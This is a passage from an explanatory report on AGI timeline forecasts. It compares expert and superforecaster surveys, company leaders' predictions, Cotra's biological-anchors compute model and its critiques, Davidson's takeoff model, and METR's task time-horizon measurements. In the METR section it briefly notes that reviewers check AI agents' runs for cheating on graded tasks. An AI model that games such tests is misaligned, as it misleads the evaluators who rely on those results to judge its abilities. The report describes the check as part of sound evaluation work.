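| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the chance of AGI passes 50% in the late 2050s. Experts also gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving within about thirteen years.

The same experts expected that by 2030 AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with 80% success. They therefore expected about two decades to pass between that milestone and AI that meets LEAP's definition of AGI. Part of that gap must be because the definition covers every office occupation.

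The superforecasters' median of 2047 is striking because they used to be much more sceptical. In 2022, the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated long-range risks and tried to persuade each other. The median superforecaster then gave AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, as judged by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2026, the LEAP superforecasters gave it about a 40% chance by 2047. The definitions of AGI differ, but probably not by enough to explain the doubling.

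Superforecasters on the panel have also raised their estimates of AI's impact faster than experts have. LEAP asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which 7 is a "technology of the decade", like credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

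Experts on the LEAP panel disagree widely. When asked in 2025 how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of them gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

A different LEAP question has drawn serious criticism. In the survey's first wave, panelists had to choose which of three scenarios would best match AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the "slow" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that this left no option for stagnation and could have pulled respondents towards expecting fast progress. It notes that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus did not expect such household robots until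 mid-2032.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario described could still choose it, since they only had to pick the best match. The author added that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This reply addresses the complaint about missing options, but not the one about anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to whatever they have just read. A second version of the question with a true stagnation scenario would have tested for anchoring.

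The institute had also misreported the answers. Panelists had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute presented these shares as probabilities, such as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted share doesn't measure how likely a forecaster thinks an outcome is. A forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario would answer "30%", and one who thinks this only slightly more likely than not would give the same answer. The institute corrected its report in December 2025.

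Neither fault affects the 2050 median, because LEAP asked directly for a year and for the probability that most panelists would agree AGI exists. But only one wording of the AGI question has been published, and AI Impacts' experience suggests that a second could give a very different date.

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and change their forecast at any time, and the site combines the answers. Its best-known AGI question requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, assemble a model car from instructions, score highly on a broad exam and solve interview-level programming problems. The car assembly makes the test harder than LEAP's in one respect, but the system does not have to outperform professionals in any occupation. In December 2024 the Metaculus median was about 2031, almost twenty years earlier than the date LEAP's experts gave in 2026.

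In November 2026, some professional forecasters moved to much earlier dates. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Sentinel, a group that watches for global catastrophes, brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028. In the same month, the AI Futures Project moved its date for automated AI researchers to 2027. LEAP's panel answered half a year earlier, so its dates don't reflect whatever changed these forecasters' minds.

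### What company leaders have predicted

Company leaders give earlier dates than any of the survey medians, but they rarely attach a probability.

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, posted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. The prediction-tracking site AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed (*Every AI forecast, graded against reality*, 2026).

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in a September 2024 essay that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If "a few" means two to four, it would arrive between 2030 and 2035. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. AGI would come before superintelligence, but how long before is disputed. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher saw only a 10% chance that AI would become vastly better than humans at all professions within two years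 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI" to "AGI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. In October 2024 he wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

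By comparison, Demis Hassabis's estimate of 2028 or perhaps 2029 is cautious, while Greg Brockman of OpenAI considers that AGI has already arrived.

Amodei's phrase "as early as 2026" describes the early end of a range, so a 10% chance of success by then might have been enough to justify it. His later statement describes what the company expected to happen. Journalists often report both kinds of statement as median forecasts, which makes company leaders look more certain, and more often wrong, than they are.

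Investors make such predictions too. Nathan Benaich, who wrote "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report*, runs a fund that invests in AI companies. Unlike most people who predict AGI, he grades his predictions every year. Of the ten he made in 2025, he counted two as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong, according to Lee. He also sensibly counts a prediction with several conditions as correct only if all of them come true, but he can't apply that rule to "AGI 2027" because it has no conditions.

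### "10,000 predictions analyzed"

Many articles about AGI cite a compilation by the research firm AIMultiple, and their headlines describe it as an analysis of about 8,600 or 10,000 predictions. It combines surveys of researchers, forecasts from prediction platforms and statements by individuals. The large number of predictions is weak evidence of when AGI will arrive.

Most of the evidence on researchers' expectations comes from a few large surveys. The three AI Impacts surveys in the table above had 3,868 respondents in total, but not all of them gave a date for AGI. In 2023, AI Impacts calculated the HLMI date from the answers of 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents. Some researchers were probably counted more than once, because the organisers invited authors from the same conferences in successive years.

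Pooling also mixes forecasts from very different times. AI Impacts lists a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI and one of 72 people at two 2012 conferences, both with a median of 2040. Those respondents had never seen a large language model. Their answers help check how well people predicted progress, but they do not add evidence about what people who have seen today's systems expect.

A larger sample reduces only the random error that comes from which researchers happen to be asked. Going from 1,714 answers to 10,000 would make that error about 2.4 times smaller, but it would not reduce errors that many respondents share or differences in what the questions mean. For example, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved AI Impacts' date by 69 years. Readers would learn more about what experts think from one well-designed survey, read with its exact wording, than from the whole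 pool.

### Who answers, and why it matters

Every group that predicts when AGI will arrive is self-selected in some way. AI researchers chose their field, often because they thought it had a future, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent people optimistic about its potential. The effect is stronger in smaller groups. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected its answers around a 2026 invitation-only meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks. Few people would build a career on the dangers of advanced AI if they thought it was a century away, so early dates from this group are weaker evidence that AGI is near than the same dates from a random sample of computer scientists would be.

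No group has all the kinds of expertise that the question needs. Researchers understand the methods, but the typical respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for only five years, and few had any practice in forecasting. Superforecasters have that practice, mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within months or a few years. Assuming that things will go on much as before usually works on such questions, but it may mislead them when a technology is accelerating. Todd found that they underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months more than the experts did. Economists and policy researchers, who also sit on the LEAP panel, know how long new technologies take to spread, so they may give later dates even when the question is about capability.

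Company leaders have better information than other forecasters, but also more reason to say that AGI is close. They see models months before the public does and know how much computing they have ordered. But they need to raise enormous sums and recruit scarce researchers, which is easier if AGI seems close. This is a good reason to discount their dates, but not to dismiss them. Todd found that the leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that anyone who read "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. That record covers near-term progress, which leaders can partly see in their own laboratories, so it is a weaker guide to a date several years away.

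Researchers who answer an anonymous survey, by contrast, have no incentive to give an early date, but they also face no penalty for a careless one. AI Impacts pays them the same amount whatever they answer. LEAP tries to reward accuracy, but it cannot pay a forecaster in 2026 for being right about 2050. It therefore scores some long-range questions against the panel's own later conclusions, which gives panelists a reason to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology.

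Many of these biases matter less when the same kind of people answer the same question again. If researchers are too optimistic about their field, they were presumably about as optimistic in 2022 as in 2023, so their optimism can't explain why their forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier between the two surveys. Superforecasters, who have different training and much less at stake in the field, have also shortened their timelines. The shift toward earlier dates in these groups is better established than any of the dates they give.

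## Can the date be calculated from growth in computing power?

In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to calculate when AGI would arrive instead of surveying opinions. Kurzweil had worked out when $1,000 would buy a computer as fast as a brain. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a system with human-like abilities, and when a developer could afford it. She warned that her numbers were "very much in flux", but many people who work on AI risk adopted her dates.

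Cotra's model gave a 50% chance by 2052. Computing power and algorithms have since improved much faster than it assumed, and repeating the calculation with measured growth rates gives dates in the early 2030s. Both estimates assume that present methods will produce artificial general intelligence with enough computation.

### The biological anchors

Cotra forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", a trained model that, run in many copies, would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. She defined it by its impact rather than its skill, so her dates are only roughly comparable with dates for AGI.

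The calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Project how quickly better algorithms will reduce that number.
3. Project how many operations the best-funded developer will be able to buy, from trends in chip prices and spending.
4. Find the year in which the developer can afford what the training requires.

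Nobody knows the number in the first step. Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and asked how much it took to "train" one. She came up with six answers, called the biological anchors. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes each of them in its guide *Grokking bioanchors*.

The smallest estimate counts the computation in one brain between birth and age 32. This came to about 10²⁷ FLOP, which Cotra raised to 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The largest estimate treats evolution as a search that produced the human brain. It adds up the computation done by every animal since the first neurons, assuming that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm.

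Three anchors in the middle ask what it would take to train a neural network as powerful as a brain:

training compute = operations per second of experience × number of training examples × seconds of experience per example

The first quantity comes from the brain. The second depends on the size of the network, because larger networks need more examples. The third, the "effective horizon length", is how long the system must act before anyone can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. This is the time it takes to read a sentence if the program judges whether the sentence is true, but it could be decades if the program plans a career. Cotra considered this her largest source of uncertainty, so she used three ranges for it. The last anchor, the genome, uses the brain's speed but a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and each example lasts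 years.

| Anchor | Middle estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

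For the other steps, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining the steps, she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100.

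### The sum behind the date

A single formula reproduces most of this:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(annual growth)

"Effective compute" is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, and the gap is the factor by which it still has to grow. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. The middle of Cotra's range is near 10³⁵ FLOP, so the gap was a factor of about a trillion (10¹²).

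Her assumptions imply yearly growth of about 1.32-fold from better algorithms, 1.32-fold from cheaper computing and 1.41-fold from higher spending, or about 2.5-fold combined. That is 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap of 12 orders of magnitude closes in 30 years, in 2050. It would take about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

This simplified calculation shows which numbers most affect the date. Cotra's full model spreads probability over a wide range of computing requirements, assumes a jump in spending between 2020 and 2025, and limits how far prices can fall and algorithms can improve.

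| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Year at 2.5-fold growth | Year at 3.6-fold | Year at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 9 | 2043 | 2036 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10 | 2045 | 2038 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 11.5 | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 14 | 2055 | 2045 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 18 | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

### What growth turned out to be

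The 10.7-fold column is closest to what happened. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared the forecast with Epoch AI's measurements. The computation used in the largest training runs had grown about 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, for a combined growth of 10.7-fold a year. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the total growth that Cotra expected, but her inputs multiply to about 2.5. The 3.6-fold column is better read as the growth from computation alone, had algorithms not improved.

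Cotra forecast spending and chip prices well. She left out growth in the length of training runs, which Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates at 1.4-fold a year since 2020. More than half of the shortfall came from her assumption that algorithms would improve about 1.3-fold a year instead of threefold.

Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Her main source was a study of six image-recognition programs built between 2012 and 2019. The last needed 44 times less computation than the first to reach the same accuracy, so the computation required had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on something as broad as transformative AI. Alexander points to later research suggesting the opposite, that efficiency improves much faster on tasks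 at the frontier. Matching an old image-recognition program was easy by 2019, and most of the gains had already been made.

The slowdown she added was a secondary problem. Without it, using the 16-month figure, effective compute would have grown about 3.1-fold a year and the gap would have taken 24 years to close, still twice as long as at the measured rate. She also capped the total gain from algorithms at between a hundredfold and a hundred-thousandfold, depending on the anchor. At threefold a year, algorithms pass a hundredfold in just over four years, so anyone who corrects the rate has to raise or drop the caps too.

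The threefold figure is less certain than the figure for computation. Anyone with the specifications of a training run can count its operations, but researchers have to infer efficiency by comparing different models on the same task. Some improvements help one generation of models but not the next.

### Davidson's model and its revision

Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, accounted for AI that can do part of the work of AI research, which Cotra had left out. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), he estimated that AI able to do every cognitive task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 2.5-fold a year, crossing that gap would take ten years. Davidson's median estimate was three years, according to the abstract published by Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.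 In his simulation, partly capable AI attracts far more investment and speeds up the research that produces its successors.

Alexander gives 2043 as the model's median date for AGI. With its default settings, the online version gave about 2040 for full economic automation, the point at which AI could profitably do every task that people were paid for in 2020. John Crox made two changes to that version in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025).

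The first was to replace Davidson's growth of about 2.5-fold a year with Epoch AI's figures, which Crox calculated came to about twelvefold. The second was to lower the effective compute that AGI would need from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². To get the new figure, he worked forward from existing systems, estimating that the best models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He then applied Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute.

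| Inputs | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's originals | 2040 |
| Measured growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then added slowdowns in spending and research and built three scenarios. The fastest, which was clearly too fast, reached full automation in 2026, the central one in 2027 or 2028, and the slowest in 2035. The average was 2030.

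Alexander says the 2030 date comes from putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, but those numbers account for only about half of the change. The rest depends on the 2.5% estimate of how much of a researcher's job the models of 2024 could do, which nobody has measured. Crox based it on tests in which AI matched researchers working for a few hours on well-defined problems. He calls this change the more debatable of the two and notes that a true figure of 0.25% or 15% would shift the result substantially. The part of the revision based on good data therefore supports a date in the mid-2030s, and moving the date to 2030 depends on a guess.

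Growth also can't continue at this pace for long. On the 10.7-fold path, the system that closes the twelve-order gap in 2032 would take about 3 × 10²⁹ actual operations to train, with better algorithms supplying the rest. Crox expects energy supply to become a serious constraint at about 10²⁹ operations, and chip production and data at about 10³⁰. By then a developer would also need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers for each generation. Training runs will probably stop getting longer before then, since Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile and that developers will reach that length around 2027. That alone would delay the 2032 date by less than a year. A limit on power or money would matter much more, because it would leave most of the remaining progress to algorithms.

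### Does everything hang on one or two inputs?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's two-hundred-page report rested on little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, since after enough doublings a developer can afford any amount of computing power, however absurd. He added that the report's forecast of algorithmic progress came from one paper on image classifiers.

He was right about how the model behaves but picked the wrong input. At Cotra's growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, multiplying the requirement by ten delays the date by two and a half years. Raising the growth rate to 10.7-fold a year brings the date forward by eighteen years. She would have had to cut the requirement by a factor of more than ten million to get the same effect. The growth rate therefore mattered more than the choice of anchor, although she spent the least time on the growth rate and the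 most on the anchor.

That is a weakness of the 2020 forecast more than of the method. An uncertain growth rate should produce a very wide spread of dates, and Cotra's spread was too narrow at the early end. She gave less than a 10% chance to arrival as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. Before most of the data came in, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research pointed out that Cotra had entered the rates for prices and algorithms as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model overconfident.

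### Were the brain comparisons ever right?

Alexander defends the anchors by arguing that the extreme ones cancel out. The date barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible anchor, which assumes a network as powerful as a brain and a horizon of hours to days.

Critics replied in 2026 that this doesn't show the anchors measure anything. Averaging helps when each estimate is a rough measurement of the right quantity, and nobody has given a good reason to think that the computation done by nematodes is relevant to training an AI. The commenter David Schneider-Joseph, whom Alexander quotes in *Open Thread 422*, raised a more specific problem. Cotra had estimated that artificial systems would be about 300 times less efficient than the brain, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. She was supposed to be estimating the computation required with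 the algorithms of 2020, but those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the requirement changes by a factor of about three billion over twenty years.

This objection seems correct. Events since 2020 have tested the growth rates but not the requirement. The only anchor that effective compute has passed is the human lifetime, in about 2025. AI has not yet had an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, so that anchor was probably too low, as Cotra thought when she gave it a weight of 5%. Effective compute would reach the next anchor in 2029.

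Refining the anchors changes the date little. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt used the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun to calculate an upper limit of 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP on evolution's computation. That is a fifth of Cotra's figure, and it moves that anchor's date by less than two years even at her slow growth rate. Faster growth also brings the anchors' dates closer together. From the short horizon to all of evolution, they span 22 years at 2.5-fold annual growth but only about 8 at 10.7-fold. If growth stayed that fast, the choice of anchor would hardly matter, provided the true requirement was somewhere in the range.

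### Can the method work at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thinks the date can't be calculated from growth in computing power. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a set of imaginary dialogues with forecasters from Moravec to Open Philanthropy, he argues that the date depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the growth in computing power, but he argues that they know almost nothing about how much AGI needs, and that they can't estimate it from the brain because a machine would use computation so differently. He compares such an estimate to predicting that the first AGI will run on 20 watts because a brain does.

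He also suspected that the answer came before the calculation. According to a rule he credits to the writer Charles Platt, forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report gave 2050. Her decision to assume slower algorithmic progress lends the suspicion some support, since it moved the result from 24 years to 30. But she stated that decision openly and invited readers to change it. The same calculation with measured growth gives 12 years, so the method does not inherently produce an answer of thirty.

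Yudkowsky's best argument is against treating new ideas as if they only reduced the computation a task needs. If better algorithms halve that amount every two or three years, then a team in 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players a decade later, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. Yudkowsky finds this absurd. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the figure would be about 60,000, which is easier to believe, but nobody knows whether the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo with any amount of hardware. Effective compute can stop being a meaningful measure when a field changes its methods.

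Cotra has fared better on this point since 2020. Developers still train neural networks, and the networks have mostly improved as predicted with more computation. The main exception came around 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Alexander thinks this change was too small to be the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky had in mind, but some of Alexander's critics disagree. It was a change of training method within deep learning, but it exposed a gap in Cotra's model, because a system can now improve by using more computation for each answer as well as for training.

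Yudkowsky was more clearly right about the direction of the error. Researchers learn more over time and look for methods that need less computing power, so an estimate of the computing power AGI would need with today's knowledge will tend to be too high. He therefore expected AGI before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or because people would find something better first. So far, deep learning has progressed faster than she expected. But his argument doesn't give a date, and he thinks nobody can predict one until perhaps two years before AGI arrives.

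### Would enough computation be enough?

Someone who doubts that present methods can produce AGI can accept every growth rate above and still reject the date. Cotra's calculation starts with an estimate of how much computation it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms. The skeptic thinks no amount would be enough, which would make the gap in the formula infinite. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* gives reasons why the neural-network designs of 2022 might not scale to AGI.

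As a rough estimate, a reader who accepts the rest of Cotra's model but sees an even chance that such methods never suffice would halve its probabilities, to 25% by 2052 and 39% by 2100. Faster growth in computing power would bring the dates forward but would not raise the ceiling on the probability. The reader would also have to add back any chance that researchers find another method, and Cotra thought her model underestimated the later probabilities for this reason.

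The evolution anchor was supposed to answer part of this objection. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the report is more useful for setting limits on the date than for predicting it. Evolution produced general intelligence, so a developer with enough computing power to repeat its whole search should be able to find a design that works, even if today's designs don't. But Lin points out that a search needs a defined set of candidates. Nobody knows how to specify a set of programs that is sure to contain an AGI and that a computer could search efficiently. Without such a set, 10⁴¹ operations may not be an upper limit.

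## Can the date be read from what AI can already do?

Cotra's calculation starts from the amount of computation that AGI would need, which nobody knows. Other forecasters avoid needing that number by measuring what AI can already do and how fast it is improving, then extending the trend. Their dates are among the earliest. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecast automated AI researchers for 2027.

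The trends behind such dates are steep and fairly robust, but it is much less clear what point on them would count as AGI. The 2027 forecast also relies heavily on evidence about a single company, and much of that evidence is secret.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, the independent evaluator that studied Anthropic's rate of progress, compares tasks by how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. The method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

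1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can grade. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.
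3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check its runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has roughly this form, where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵏ)

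When the task length t equals the horizon h, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. If k were 1, the chance would be 80% when t is a quarter of h, so a system with a 27-hour horizon would have at least an 80% chance of success only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

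### Extending the trend

The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the figure was up to 27 hours by November 2026, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR had to add harder tasks to measure this. Its *Progress Report* (2026), covering the winter of 2025–26, already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The rise from one hour to 27 implies a slower doubling time of about 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

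Anyone can extend the trend with a version of the formula used for Kurzweil's dates:

months from November 2026 = 3.6 × log₂(target in hours ÷ 27)

| Length of task | Doublings needed | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 | Autumn 2028 |
| A forty-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 | Spring 2030 |

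If the trend continues, each tenfold increase in the target horizon delays the forecast by only a year. Someone who thinks AGI needs a horizon of a whole career would therefore expect it less than three years after someone who thinks a month is enough.

Errors in the measured horizons also matter less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, horizons grow by that factor in about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling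 time.

A real change in the pace would matter far more. If the doubling time lengthened to seven months, AI would not reach tasks that take a person a working year until mid-2030. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a definite date. Some forecasters still expect growth to become faster than exponential. A person who can run a six-month project can usually run a twelve-month one, so at some point extra length may stop adding much difficulty. Limits on power, chips and money could instead slow growth.

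### Why no time horizon is known to equal AGI

METR's tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It has found similar exponential growth in other fields, from different starting points. If AI's horizon in some occupation were a thousandth of its horizon in software, that horizon would be about a minute and a half today. If it grew at the same rate, that occupation would lag software by three years. LEAP's definition of AGI covers every office occupation, so the slowest one would determine the date.

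The horizon also measures tasks by how long they take someone new to the job. METR gives the people it times roughly the same instructions as the AI, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or new hire could do in two hours. An employee who already knew the project would often need less time. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

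The technologist Ramez Naam tried to measure the effect of this messiness in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compared data that OpenAI and Google had published on AI use inside the companies with horizons extrapolated from METR's results. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

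That comparison probably overstates the gap. METR mostly uses tasks that a person has completed, while a researcher may give an AI something that nobody could do. If more than a fifth of researchers' requests were impossible, no system could reach 80% success at any task length. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months is short, but if AI keeps improving more slowly on real work than on the tests, dates based on the tests will be too early.

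The LEAP panel's answers show how little people agree on what a time horizon means. Its experts expected AGI to arrive two decades after AI could do eight-hour software tasks. At METR's current pace, the time horizon would double 67 times in those two decades. The experts must have expected the trend to slow drastically, or thought that it measured only a small part of what AGI requires.

### The AI Futures Model

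The AI Futures Project tries to connect what AI can do today to later events. Its model simulates research at a leading AI company. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at writing code and at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

The model's first main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. A Superhuman AI Researcher can also replace the people who decide what to investigate. Top-Expert-Dominating AI can do all white-collar work, so it is the closest of the three to AGI.

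The group originally used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this method serviceable but said it had "huge weaknesses". They did not know what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or even whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up programmers.

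In the simplest version, what grows exponentially is the gain, meaning the speed-up minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months

That leads to May 2028. But the starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in an April 2026 survey. Starting at 1.04 would move the date to spring 2030. Starting at 4, with the 3.6-month doubling time that the staff surveys suggest, would move it to June 2027.

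Neither source is reliable. METR's number is probably too low, because some developers declined to take part, or kept tasks out of the study, when they expected AI to help. The staff surveys' estimates are probably too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey in May and found that the results provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

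Lifland and colleagues reply that staff could exaggerate without distorting the trend if they always exaggerated to the same degree. This is largely right. If the true gain were a quarter of what staff report, the date would move by two doublings, or about seven months. The assumption of a constant doubling time is more doubtful. In METR (2026), a separate survey of AI users published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. By those answers, the gain had been doubling about every seven months but would take about twenty months to double again. These figures can't be used directly in the formula because they measure the value of work rather than coding speed, but the respondents did not expect the exponential to continue.

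### From "AI 2027" to August 2026

In August 2026 the group compared its "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, with what had happened since and found that events were moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed in April 2027 would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028.

Their own August forecasts for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies went as fast as they technically could, were as follows:

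| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Only Kokotajlo's median was still in 2027, and that was for the earliest milestone. He gave a Superhuman AI Researcher even odds of arriving before 2029. The three had worked on the same model and seen the same evidence, but the dates by which they put the odds of arrival at 90% are four decades apart. Their early dates are much closer together, since all three saw at least a 10% chance of arrival within a year. They disagreed about how long it might take if the trend failed.

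Time horizons, coding speed-ups and AI companies' revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which encouraged the forecasters. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each method sets the same input to the model, the effective compute required, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later the group abandoned these dates, mainly because of what METR had found inside Anthropic. A small METR team worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment.

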